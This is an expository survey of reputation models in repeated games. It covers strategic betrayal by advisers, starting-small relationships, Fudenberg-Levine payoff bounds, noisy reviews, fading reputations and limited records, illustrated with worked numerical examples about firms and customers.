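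In a simple example, the stakes determine when the enemy betrays the client. Each period has an amount x at stake, which the client gains by following true advice and loses by following false advice. The enemy's payoffs are the reverse. A friend always tells the truth. The client finds out after each period whether the advice was true and never again listens to an adviser who lied.

An enemy that tells the truth now in order to lie next period gives up a gain of x and also suffers a loss of x. It therefore prefers to wait a period if

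δ × next period's stake > 2 × this period's stake.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the stakes in four successive periods are 1, 3, 10 and 12.

| Period of first lie | Stake in that period | Enemy's total payoff, discounted to period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 12 | −3.1 |

The enemy tells the truth twice, then lies in period 3. The stake is higher in period 4, but waiting until then would mean giving true advice in period 3, when 10 is at stake.

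If the client initially believes there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend (μ = 60%), it will follow the advice in period 3 even though it knows that an enemy would lie then. Its belief stays at 60% through the first two periods because an enemy would have given the same accurate advice. The client learns nothing about the adviser until period 3, after it has put 10 at risk. A good record on small matters is therefore poor evidence of how an adviser will behave on a large one.

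If μ were 40% and an enemy adviser always lied, the client would disregard the advice. An enemy would therefore have to tell the truth sometimes to have any influence, and its reputation would grow gradually, as in the chain-store game.

The condition for waiting depends on the ratio between the two stakes, so making every stake ten times smaller would not change when the enemy lies. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes the same point about a borrower with no hidden type. Each period, the borrower can repay a loan of $1 and keep a profit of, say, $0.20, or run off with the dollar and never borrow again. Repaying is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.8. Lending 50 cents instead halves both the profit from repaying and the gain from running off, so the minimum δ is still 0.8.

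Uneven profits make trust harder to sustain. If the profit is equally likely to be $0.10 or $0.30 in any period, the average is the same as with a steady $0.20, but the borrower needs a δ of about 0.82 to repay when the profit is low. A borrower with δ = 0.81 will still repay if the lender lends only about 93 cents in low-profit periods.

### Starting small

A client or lender who controls the stakes can use them to learn whether the other party is honest. For example, a buyer might pay in advance for orders worth up to 10. An honest supplier fills every order, which earns the buyer the value of the order. A dishonest supplier gains the value of an order by taking the money and disappearing, and its costs are so high that filling the order would lose it the same amount. These are the enemy's payoffs in the last example, so the dishonest supplier cheats under the same condition.

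Suppose the buyer believes there is only a 5% chance that the supplier is honest, and δ is again 0.9. If the buyer places full orders from the start, it expects to lose 9 on the first. Later orders would be worth 90 if the supplier is honest, but a 5% chance of 90 is worth only 4.5, so the buyer would do better not to begin.

Now let the orders be 1, 2.2, 4.84 and then 10 from the fourth period on. Each order is less than 2/δ (about 2.22) times the one before, so a dishonest supplier gains nothing by waiting and cheats on the first order. The buyer's expected loss to dishonest suppliers is 0.95, and its 5% chance of a lasting relationship is now worth 4.0. Its net expected gain is about 3, so the relationship is worth starting.

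The buyer can't go straight from an order of 1 to an order of 10, because a dishonest supplier who expected that would fill the small order, losing 1, and then steal 10. The same incentive makes the gradual schedule hard to keep to. Once a supplier has filled the first order, the buyer is sure that it is honest and would like to place a full order immediately. A dishonest supplier who foresees this will fill the first order too, so filling it no longer proves that a supplier is honest.

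Whether partners can stick to a plan affects how quickly they learn about each other. *Starting Small and Commitment* and *Starting small and renegotiation* both study partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other and the partners set the stakes together. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the most efficient equilibria generally begin with low stakes and the types separate quickly. Good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) adds the requirement that the partners would not later choose to change the plan. The only equilibrium that meets this requirement also starts small, but the types separate more slowly.

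Firms that buy from suppliers in developing countries sometimes begin with a trial order or pilot project. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) analyses this practice as a way to learn whether a supplier can complete a large project, so a small order can be informative even if the supplier has no wish to cheat.

Low initial stakes can also delay betrayal instead of provoking it. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) consider a manufacturer who knows the state of demand and recommends a retail price. The retailer may share the manufacturer's aims or secretly prefer a higher price. A retailer that departs from the recommendation reveals its bias and never gets useful information again.

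In their model, demand is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each side's loss is the stake times the square of the gap between the actual price and its preferred price. Suppose there are two periods, and a biased retailer prefers a price higher by b. If it follows the first recommendation, it loses b² per unit of the first stake. If it ignores the recommendation, it has to set the second price without information and loses 1/4 per unit of the second stake. If the manufacturer would give honest advice in the second period, the biased retailer follows the first recommendation when the second stake is at least 4b² times the first, which is four times for b = 1 and sixteen times for b = 2. Atakan and colleagues likewise find that a larger potential conflict leads to smaller initial stakes that grow faster.

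The manufacturer benefits from communicating even with a biased retailer, so it does not try to expose one at once. When the potential bias is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both sides keeps a biased retailer indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it. The biased retailer follows the recommendation just often enough for its reputation to support honest advice in the next period. The manufacturer raises the stakes fast enough to give the retailer a reason to behave, whereas the buyer in the earlier example wanted orders to grow slowly enough that a cheat would act immediately.

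### When every type is tempted

A friend who never lies and a supplier who never cheats are commitment types. In practice, all sellers and advisers may be tempted to cheat or lie, some more than others. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) drops the commitment type and asks what reputation can achieve when every type would gain from a betrayal.

In each period, a new buyer decides whether to trust a long-run seller. If the buyer does not trust the seller, both get 0. If the buyer does, the seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is the seller's private cost of high effort. Every possible θ is between 0 and 1, so every type of seller prefers low effort once trusted. Buyers see all past outcomes, and they trust only if the chance of high effort is at least γ.

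If the seller could publicly commit to any policy, it would choose high effort with probability γ, just enough to win trust. This policy is called its Stackelberg action, and the resulting payoff, 1 − γθ, is its Stackelberg payoff. If it cannot commit and everyone knows its cost, a patient seller can earn at most 1 − θ. Buyers trust it only when it exerts high effort at least some of the time, so always choosing high effort must be as good for it as anything else it does, and always choosing high effort earns at most 1 − θ per period.

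With hidden costs, Pei shows that the most a very patient seller can earn is, to a close approximation,

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. The first term is the seller's own Stackelberg payoff. The second is a multiplier below 1, and it is the same for every type. It does not depend on how likely the lowest-cost type is, as long as the probability is positive.

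Suppose γ is 1/2 and the cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. The multiplier is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

| Seller's payoff | Cost 0.2 | Cost 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers know the cost | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cost is hidden, best equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Stackelberg payoff | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The low-cost seller gains nothing from hiding its type, because there is no better type for it to imitate. The high-cost seller gains a good deal, but two constraints keep its payoff below 0.70. Buyers learn to predict a seller's conduct well over time, so they will keep trusting it only if it exerts high effort in at least half the periods when they trust it. The high-cost seller also can't do so well that the low-cost seller could earn more than 0.80 by copying it. The best pattern that satisfies both constraints is high effort in 44% of periods, low effort in 44% and no trust in the remaining 11%, with later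 periods counting for less because of discounting.

To earn 0.62, the high-cost seller has to betray buyers repeatedly without using up its reputation, which here means the probability that it is the low-cost type. It can do this because the low-cost seller sometimes betrays buyers too. Suppose the low-cost seller would exert high effort with probability 60% and the high-cost seller with probability 45%. One betrayal lowers a reputation of 50% to 42%, and one good transaction then raises it to 49%. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, reputation rises and falls in such small steps for a long time. Eventually buyers stop learning. A seller that has betrayed too often can't profit from further betrayals, and one that has convinced buyers that its cost is low must then exert high effort whenever they trust it.

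These predictions differ from those of models with a commitment type. If the good type never betrays, a single lapse destroys a reputation, as in the promise-keeping example. In Pei's model, a lapse does limited damage, and Pei cites studies of online markets in which one new bad rating hardly affected the sales or prices of sellers with many good ones. Those findings fit any model in which buyers learn gradually, which can include commitment-type models if buyers observe conduct with some error.

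Some commitment-type models assume a type that plays the Stackelberg action in every period, choosing high effort with the same probability each time. Pei finds that no type of seller does this in the equilibria that are best for the seller. A player would randomize this way forever only if it did not care about the outcome. The payoffs these models predict are easier to defend, because the multiplier approaches 1 as θ₁ approaches 0. If buyers think the seller might have a cost of only 0.02, the high-cost seller in the example can earn 0.69, almost its full Stackelberg payoff, even though every type is tempted to choose low effort.

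Pei (2023) later applied this approach to communication, where the sender's cost of lying is private. Like Sobel's enemy, the sender benefits from looking more honest than it is. It prefers to imitate the types with the highest cost of lying, since receivers trust them most.

The formula gives the most a seller can earn, but much worse equilibria also exist. In one, buyers never trust the seller, so it never gets a chance to show how it would have behaved. Adding a commitment type does not rule out this equilibrium when the buyer moves first, because a buyer who stays away learns nothing about the seller. When both move at the same time, later buyers can see the seller's effort even if nobody bought, so a commitment type can rule out such bad equilibria.

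## What can a patient player secure whatever else the audience believes?

Most of the results so far assume a particular odd type. The rivals feared a firm that always fights, and Column thought Row might be playing tit-for-tat. The conclusions may therefore come from the theorist's choice of type rather than from reputation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that if the theorist can choose the odd type, even a very unlikely one can support almost any outcome of a long game.

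### Choosing the type to fit the outcome

The folk theorem applies to games that repeat forever without hidden types. If the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the same wide range of payoffs can arise in a game with a known last round if there is a small doubt about the players' types.

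Suppose a theorist wants to justify a lopsided pattern in the prisoner's dilemma from the last section. Both players cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Row defects while Column cooperates. Row averages 1.1 and Column 0.4. Suppose also that each player has a 1% chance of being an unusual type that follows this pattern until either player departs from it, then defects forever.

A normal player who breaks the pattern earns at most 1.2 in that round and nothing afterwards. A normal player who keeps to it has a 1% chance of facing a partner who will keep to it until the end, and otherwise risks only a small loss. With these payoffs, keeping to the pattern is better whenever about 350 or more rounds remain. A game of 10,000 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which normal players follow the pattern for at least the first 9,600 rounds, and their average payoffs are close to 1.1 and 0.4.

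A different odd type would have produced equal cooperation, or a split that favours Column. With more elaborate types, which punish a departure for a set number of rounds, Fudenberg and Maskin can get as close as they like to any pair of payoffs the folk theorem allows in a two-player game. They add that economists who find some odd types more plausible than others can still use the method to choose among equilibria.

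### A bound that holds in every equilibrium

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) looked for the least that a patient player could earn in any Nash equilibrium when the audience believes many odd types are possible. Solving for the equilibrium strategies with so many types would be very hard. Wolitzky describes Fudenberg and Levine's key insight as looking for limits on payoffs instead.

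In the basic model, a long-run player meets an endless line of short-run players. The two sides move simultaneously in each period, and everyone sees all past actions. The Stackelberg action is the single action the long-run player would most like to be publicly bound to, assuming that a short-run player with several best replies picks the one worst for the long-run player. The Stackelberg type takes this action in every period.

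The theorem requires only that the audience give the Stackelberg type some positive probability. In every Nash equilibrium, the normal player then gets at least its Stackelberg payoff minus a shortfall that shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

To prove it, suppose the normal player takes the Stackelberg action in every period, whether or not its equilibrium strategy calls for this. Let p be the audience's probability, in a given period, that the player will take the action. This counts every type that might take it, including the normal one. When the player does take it, Bayes' rule gives

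new μ = μ/p,

where μ is the reputation for being the Stackelberg type. Since p is at most 1, μ never falls along this path. Whenever p is at or below some level q, μ rises by a factor of at least 1/q. If this happens n times, the starting μ has grown to at least μ/qⁿ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

n ≤ log μ / log q.

The limit depends on the prior and on q. It is the same for every discount factor and every equilibrium.

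If q is high enough, the audience's best reply whenever p is above q is also a best reply to the Stackelberg action itself. Some q below 1 always works if the number of actions is finite. A player that always takes the Stackelberg action then gets at least its Stackelberg payoff in all but n periods. If the player is patient, a fixed number of bad periods hardly affects its average, so it earns close to the Stackelberg payoff or more. Nobody can gain by changing strategy in an equilibrium, so the player's equilibrium payoff is at least this high.

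The argument doesn't depend on off-path beliefs. The Stackelberg type has positive probability and always takes the action, so an unbroken record of that action also has positive probability, and the audience can always apply Bayes' rule to it. Wolitzky points out that the proof works even without a full equilibrium, as long as the audience responds optimally to some strategy of the normal player and the normal player responds optimally to the audience's strategy.

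It does need the player to survive the bad periods, which is not assured in the games with permanent exit that Luo studies.

### The guarantee in the product-choice game

The firm and customer from the start of the report are playing the product-choice game. High effort earns the firm 2 if the customer buys the expensive product and 0 if the customer buys the cheap one. Low effort earns it 3 and 1, respectively. The Stackelberg action is high effort, and the Stackelberg payoff is 2.

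A customer buys the expensive product if the chance of high effort is above one half, so q is 1/2. With a prior of 1%, log μ / log q is 6.64, so there can be at most six bad periods. In the slowest case, μ doubles after each bad period, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. At 64%, the probability of the Stackelberg type is enough on its own to make high effort more likely than not, so the next customer must buy the expensive product.

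Bad periods lower the firm's average payoff most if they come first. The firm then earns 0 in the first six periods and at least 2 in every later period, so its average is at least 2δ⁶. This lower bound is 1.47 at δ = 0.95 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

| Prior on the Stackelberg type | Most bad periods | Guarantee at δ = 0.95 | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | Guarantee at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
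| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1.26 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Without a hidden type, a firm with δ = 0.99 could earn anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. If the audience assigns a 1% probability to the hidden type, the firm earns at least 1.88 in every equilibrium.

The guarantee of 0.75 in the table is useless to the firm, because it can secure 1 by never making an effort. For any fixed δ, the guarantee becomes useless like this if the prior is small enough. But the prior has to be very small, because the shortfall grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. Lowering the prior from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 13 bad periods.

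Adding other odd types doesn't change these numbers. Suppose customers also think there is a 50% chance that the firm is a sleeper, which works hard for 100 periods and then shirks forever. The 101st customer may well buy the cheap product. But if the firm works hard in that period, customers can rule out the sleeper, and the lost sale counts towards the same limit of six. Mailath and Samuelson stress that the set of types may be very large and include quite crazy ones, since only the prior on the type being imitated enters the bound.

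The theorem is a strong but incomplete reply to Fudenberg and Maskin. Their examples have long-run players on both sides, and the theorem can fail when the audience is long-lived too. It also does not cover an audience that is certain the Stackelberg type does not exist. Still, believing that some firm always does good work is much easier to defend than believing in a type designed around one lopsided pattern.

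### When the audience sees only noisy signals

Customers often see reviews instead of effort. Suppose a firm gets a good review with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. Even a firm that always works hard gets a bad review a third of the time. Each bad review can lower μ, so the simple count of doublings no longer works.

In 1992, Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to this case with more advanced probability theory. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) introduced a shorter method, which Mailath and Samuelson set out step by step. It measures how badly customers predict the next review, using relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible review, the method takes the logarithm of its true probability divided by the probability customers gave it. The prediction error is the average of these logarithms, weighted by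 the true probabilities, and is zero only if customers' probabilities match the true ones.

Suppose the firm always works hard. Customers' forecast of a whole sequence of reviews is an average over the possible types, with weight μ on the Stackelberg type, whose forecast is correct. However wrong the rest of the forecast is, customers give every sequence at least μ times its true probability. The total prediction error therefore cannot exceed log(1/μ). Relative entropy also has a convenient property: the error for a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected errors for each review, given the ones before it. Hence

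sum of expected prediction errors over all periods ≤ log(1/μ).

With a prior of 1% and natural logarithms, the limit on total expected error is 4.6. A customer buys the cheap product only if they think the probability of high effort is at most 1/2, so they expect a good review with probability at most 1/2 when the true probability is 2/3. That error is at least 0.057, so the expected number of bad periods is at most 4.6/0.057, or about 81. If customers could see effort directly, the same mistake would be an error of log 2, or 0.69, and the limit would be 6.6 bad periods, as before.

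The next table compares the guarantees for a prior of 1%. The middle column uses the earlier count of bad periods, and the last uses Gossner's bound.

| Discount factor | Customers see effort | Customers see reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

With reviews this noisy, the firm needs far more patience. But it also has more to gain, because without a hidden type it could never earn more than 1, however patient it was. To make effort worthwhile, customers would have to punish bad reviews, and a hard-working firm gets those too. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, gives the most that a firm without a hidden type can earn in this game as

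2 − (1 − g)/(g − h),

or 1 if that is larger, where g and h are the chances of a good review after high and low effort. With g = 2/3 and h = 1/3, the punishments use up the whole gain from effort. The Stackelberg type restores it, because customers who believe in that type don't need to punish the firm.

The 1992 theorem also covers types that randomise. A firm known to work hard just over half the time would still sell the expensive product and earn almost 2.5. If customers think the firm might be a type that works hard two thirds of the time, a very patient firm can secure 2.33 by imitating that type.

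Imitating a type that works two thirds of the time takes longer than imitating one that always works, even when customers see effort directly, because it is hard to tell working two thirds of the time from working half the time. If customers give the two-thirds type a 1% chance, Gossner's bound guarantees the firm a payoff of 0.71 at δ = 0.99 and 2.17 at δ = 0.999. Only the more patient firm gets a better guarantee by imitating this type than by imitating the one that always works.

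### When different strategies leave the same record

In all these proofs, customers learn to predict what they will see. If two strategies would look the same, customers can predict perfectly and still be wrong about which one the player is using. Fudenberg and Levine had already warned in 1989 that the theorem needs modifying for this reason when the players move in turn.

This is why the seller in the last section could not win over buyers who stayed away. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because a rival that doubts its threat enters and sees how it responds. Only a rival that stays out learns nothing, and the store wants rivals to stay out.

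The difficulty is greater when a player wants to be known for acting only under the right conditions. A threat to shoot anyone who takes another step deters people only if they expect to be safe when they stop. In *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky 2025), each opponent first decides whether to attack. The long-run player then gets a private signal of whether the opponent is attacking, which is right, say, 90% of the time, and decides whether to fight. Later opponents see whether it fought, but not whether the signal warned of an attack.

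The player wants a reputation for fighting only after a warning. But if this policy leads it to fight half the time, opponents could conclude that it fights at random half the time. Attacking would then be no riskier than staying peaceful. The bounds of Fudenberg and Levine and of Gossner do not rule out this conclusion, so they guarantee the player very little.

Luo and Wolitzky found that what a patient player can secure depends on whether fighting reduces its payoff less with a warning or without one. Without a warning, the player earns 1 if it holds back and x if it fights. After a warning, it earns y if it holds back and 0 if it fights. Fighting therefore reduces its payoff by 1 − x without a warning and by y with one.

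Suppose fighting reduces a normal player's payoff by less after a warning, so that y is below 1 − x. A normal player that fights a given share of the time then prefers to do so after warnings. Opponents can work this out, so they can infer the policy from the frequency of fights alone. A patient player secures its full Stackelberg payoff, which is 0.9 in this example.

If fighting lowers a normal player's payoff less when there is no warning, the player would rather fight then, which is the wrong time. If the Stackelberg type is also very unlikely, the player earns little more than 0.1 + 0.9y, the lowest payoff opponents could hold it to. With y = 0.6, that payoff is 0.64.

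Here the audience's other beliefs matter again, because the good result can fail if opponents also think the player might be committed to fighting at random with the same frequency. Luo and Wolitzky restore the result by assuming that the Stackelberg type is sufficiently more likely than any such lookalike.

A related problem arises when the audience cares about the type itself. In Wolitzky's example, diners want a restaurant whose cook is both talented and hard-working. Years of hard work will convince them that the cook works hard, but perhaps not that the cook is talented. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Effects Under Interdependent Values*, shows that the return to building a reputation can then be so low that the player strictly prefers to abandon that reputation. The player can still secure a high payoff if the payoffs are suitably ordered. Wolitzky explains this condition as meaning that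 higher effort is also good news about talent.

A short record seems to harm a patient player less than an ambiguous one. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) studies customers who see only how many times the player took each action in the last K periods. In games with a similar ordering of payoffs, a patient player can still secure nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even when K is 1.

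### When customers expect too much of a committed firm

So far, the audience has known what record the Stackelberg type would produce. Vong asks what happens if the audience is slightly wrong about that record. In the noisy review example, a firm that always works hard gets good reviews 66.7% of the time, but customers might believe that a truly committed firm would get them 68% of the time.

No firm can reach 68%, but a normal firm could produce any rate from 33.3% to 66.7% by varying its effort. Whatever the real firm does, its record will eventually fit the normal type better, and its reputation will decline. Vong proves that a very patient firm then earns no more than it could without a hidden type. With these reviews, its guarantee falls from almost 2 to at most 1. The result holds however small the customers' mistake is.

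The direction of the mistake matters. If customers expected a committed firm to get good reviews only 65% of the time, a normal firm could match that by working hard in 95% of periods. A very patient firm could then secure 2.05, slightly more than if customers had been right. In general, the guarantee still holds if some mixture of real actions could produce the record that customers expect from the commitment type.

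The guarantee can fail in the same way when customers are mistaken about something irrelevant. Suppose a tenth of reviews are inconclusive whatever the firm does, but customers expect a committed firm to get slightly fewer. The firm cannot produce that record however hard it works.

I would not read this as showing that real reputations collapse after a small misunderstanding.

The evidence builds up slowly. If customers expect a normal firm to work just as hard, believing in 68% instead of 66.7% halves the odds of commitment only about once every 1,700 periods. A firm with δ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything that far ahead. Vong's theorem applies to firms patient enough to care about such distant periods, and the original guarantee is also strongest for these firms.

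### How often must the player behave well?

The 1989 theorem is proved by calculating what a player would earn by always taking the Stackelberg action, but this does not imply that the player always takes it. In *Equilibrium behaviors in repeated games*, Li and Pei (2021) calculated how rarely a patient player can take that action when everyone sees past actions, counting each period by its discounted weight.

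Two facts limit the firm in the product-choice game. Customers buy the expensive product only if the chance of high effort is at least one half, and the firm must average at least 2, since it could secure about that much by always working. Let s be the share of periods in which customers buy the expensive product. The firm does best by working in exactly half of those periods, which earns it an average of 2.5 in them, and by shirking in the rest, which earns it 1. It therefore needs

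2.5s + (1 − s) ≥ 2,

so s must be at least 2/3, and the firm must work hard at least a third of the time.

At this minimum, the firm spends a third of its time working hard for customers who buy the expensive product, a third shirking on such customers, and a third shirking on customers who buy the cheap one. These give it payoffs of 2, 3 and 1, which average to 2. Li and Pei prove that a patient firm's frequency of high effort can be arbitrarily close to any value between one third and 1, depending on the equilibrium.

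In the equilibria with less effort, the normal firm eventually shirks, and customers then know that it is normal. Losing its reputation doesn't lower the firm's payoff, because play moves to an equilibrium that is just as good for the firm. If that equilibrium were worse, the firm would have kept imitating the Stackelberg type. Being able to build a reputation therefore protects the firm's payoff even when it doesn't build one.

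For a general version of the game, let γ be the chance of high effort that customers require, and let c be the cost of effort as a fraction of what the firm gains from selling the expensive product instead of the cheap one. The lowest possible frequency of high effort is

γ(1 − c)/(1 − γc).

Both γ and c are 1/2 in the example, so the minimum frequency of high effort is one third. Oddly, the formula implies that a subsidy of 0.5 to customers who buy the cheap product would raise this minimum to 60%. Customers would need more confidence in the firm before choosing the expensive product, so γ would rise to 3/4.

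Subsidies to an incumbent chain store's rivals have a similar effect up to a point. Li and Pei use a version of the game in which the incumbent sets its prices at the same time as the rival decides whether to enter. A small subsidy makes rivals harder to deter, so the incumbent has to fight more often to keep them out. With a large enough subsidy, rivals enter whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent stops fighting altogether.

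These conclusions concern the worst equilibrium, and a firm that already works hard all the time would not change its behaviour. The frequencies are also discounted averages, so they give little weight to the distant future. By then, a player whose actions the audience sees only through noise may have permanently lost its reputation.

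## Does a reputation last, and what must the audience see?

In the noisy review example, reviews are good with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A patient normal firm can profit for a long time from customers' belief that it may be committed to high effort, but not forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if the firm is normal, μ eventually falls close to zero and stays there in every Nash equilibrium.

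### Why an undeserved reputation fades

The reason is easiest to see in equilibria where behaviour depends only on μ. If a normal firm were certain to work hard in some period, both types would be equally likely to get a good review, so μ would be the same after a bad review as after a good one. The next customer would ignore the review, and the firm would have no reason to work hard. A normal firm must therefore shirk with some probability in every period. Its reviews are slightly worse on average than a committed firm's, so customers gradually learn which type they face.

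Suppose μ is 50% and customers expect a normal firm to work hard 90% of the time. A bad review lowers μ to 47.6%, and a good one raises it to 51.3%. Shirking once makes a bad review more likely and lowers μ by about 1.2 percentage points on average. If the firm keeps shirking a tenth of the time, the odds that it is committed typically halve about every 280 periods. After 2,000 periods, they are roughly 1 to 140.

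The general proof also covers equilibria where behaviour depends on the whole history. Customers expect μ to stay the same on average, and a probability with this property must eventually converge. Suppose it converges to a value above zero even though the firm is normal. Customers have then stopped learning from reviews, so they must expect both types to work equally hard, and they buy the expensive product whatever the latest reviews were. Once the firm becomes confident that customers will ignore its reviews for long enough, it prefers to shirk. But customers can foresee this, so they cannot keep expecting a normal firm to work hard, which contradicts the starting assumption.

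Cripps and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Every signal is possible after every action, so no single review proves that the firm shirked.
- With enough signals, customers can tell the firm's actions apart by how often each signal occurs.
- Customers have only one best reply to the committed type's action, and a normal firm facing that reply in a single encounter would rather do something else.

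High effort meets the last condition because a firm gains 1 by shirking when its customer buys the expensive product. A reputation for working exactly half the time fails this condition because customers are then indifferent between the products, so they can reward good reviews just enough to make the firm indifferent between high and low effort. If reviews are good 90% of the time after high effort and 10% after low effort, a normal firm with δ above 0.625 can keep up this reputation forever.

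If the commitment type always works hard, the theorem needs noisy reviews. If customers saw effort directly, both types could work hard in every period, because a single lapse would expose the normal firm and customers could respond by buying the cheap product from then on. With noisy reviews, a lapse doesn't reveal the firm's type. The theorem also applies to visible actions if the commitment type randomises. For example, if that type works hard three quarters of the time, one instance of shirking is only weak evidence that the firm is the normal type.

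In these games, the firm can see everything its customers know, so it can calculate its own reputation. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that reputations also disappear when the player cannot see the audience's beliefs.

### How can this fit with the guarantee to patient players?

In the last section, a firm with these reviews, a 1% prior and δ = 0.999 could secure an average of 1.84. That average is discounted to the first period, so a payoff 10,000 periods later counts for less than 0.005% of the same payoff in the first period. The firm can therefore collect nearly all of the 1.84 before its reputation disappears.

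The amount the firm can secure from the remaining periods falls with μ. It is 1.51 when μ is one in a million and drops below 1 when μ is less than about one in two trillion. Fudenberg and Levine fix the prior and find how patient the firm must be, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix δ and wait until μ is too small for a firm with that much patience. A lucky run of reviews can revive the reputation for a while, but this becomes less and less likely.

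Both results can hold in the same equilibrium. Mailath and Samuelson report that, if the firm is patient enough, this game has equilibria where the firm's payoff from the start is above 1.75, but it almost certainly ends up shirking in every period, with every customer buying the cheap product.

Cripps and colleagues give several reasons to care about a future that the firm hardly values. An observer may not know how old a relationship is, and a regulator may care about later customers as much as earlier ones. But the theorem puts no limit on how long the decline takes. At the pace in the example, many firms would close before their customers had learned much.

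### When the type can change

Mailath and Samuelson explain the result by noting that someone with unlimited evidence about a fixed characteristic will eventually discover it. A reputation can last if the characteristic changes or the evidence is limited.

A restaurant's regular customer who has a bad meal may conclude that the restaurant has a new owner. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) found in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* that the possibility of such a change can preserve reputations. In their model, there is a small chance λ after each period that a new player, with a newly drawn type, replaces the old one without customers seeing the change. However bad the record, a committed owner may have just taken over, so μ can never fall below λ times the prior.

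This floor lets a normal firm rebuild its reputation at any time. The table shows their bound for the noisy review example, with a 1% prior and δ = 0.999.

| Chance of a new owner each period | Payoff the firm can secure after any history |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.56 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.35 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.86 |

If owners change too often, past reviews reveal little about the present owner, and if they hardly ever change, the floor is so low that rebuilding a reputation takes too long. The firm can always get 1 by shirking, so the bound is useful only between these extremes.

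Changing types can also produce cycles. Mailath and Samuelson describe a version of a model by Phelan in which customers see effort directly. Suppose that each period a new owner arrives with probability 10% and is committed with probability 10%. After a lapse, μ is 1%. Each period of high effort then raises it, to 2.8%, 6%, 12%, 22%, 41% and 75%. At 75%, a normal firm shirks for certain and μ returns to 1%. At every lower level, customers put the chance of a lapse at 50%, so a firm that has spent five periods rebuilding its reputation is no safer to buy from than one that has just begun.

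New owners can matter even when there is no good type to imitate. In another model that Mailath and Samuelson discuss, a competent firm wants to distinguish itself from an inept one, which can never exert high effort. If ownership never changed, customers would become so sure of the firm's competence that a bad review would hardly matter, and the firm would stop exerting high effort. If an inept owner occasionally takes over, customers remain unsure. There is then an equilibrium in which a competent firm always exerts high effort, as long as that effort costs it little enough.

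### When customers see only recent conduct

Limited records have a different effect because customers can no longer see old misconduct. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a simple version of a model by Qingmin Liu, in which each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. Suppose customers initially think the firm is at least 50% likely to be committed (Liu's general model does not require this), and let δ be 0.9.

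A customer who sees high effort buys the expensive product. A normal firm shirks and earns 3. The next customer sees this and knows the firm is normal. From then on, the firm works hard half the time, and each customer buys the expensive product with probability 44%. As soon as the firm works hard once, its record is clean and it can exploit the next customer. A clean record is worth an average of 2 per period to the firm, compared with 1.89 for a damaged one. The difference is just enough to make a period of high effort worthwhile.

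In *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), customers see only the last K periods. A committed firm always provides the same good quality, while a normal firm either matches that quality or provides the lowest. With K = 3, one full cycle could go as follows.

| Last three periods, oldest first | What the customer knows | What a normal firm does next |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good, good | The firm may be committed | Provides low quality |
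| Good, good, low | The firm is normal | Randomises, and provides good quality this time |
| Good, low, good | The firm is normal | Randomises, and provides good quality this time |
| Low, good, good | The firm is normal | Randomises, and provides good quality this time |
| Good, good, good | The firm may be committed | Provides low quality |

If the firm provides low quality while rebuilding its reputation, it must start again, since it needs three good periods in a row. Customers trust it more and more as the low-quality period recedes, even though they can see that it is the normal type. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The next customer to see a clean record bears the loss and cannot tell that the firm has cheated before.

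A firm can always clear its record with K good periods, and if it is patient, the payoff it gives up to do so matters little. If K is large enough, the firm's payoff therefore approaches its Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. In an earlier version, *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2009) stress that their lower bound on payoffs holds at any moment of the game, not just at the beginning.

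A ratings agency can also limit what customers know. In a model by Ekmekci that Mailath and Samuelson describe, the agency sees every review but publishes only the firm's current rating, chosen from a short list. After a low rating, customers buy the cheap product for a while, and this threat keeps a normal firm working hard. Customers who see a high rating cannot tell whether the firm is committed or a normal firm that the agency is not currently punishing. In one equilibrium, a patient firm can then earn close to its Stackelberg payoff after every history, but other equilibria may be worse for the firm.

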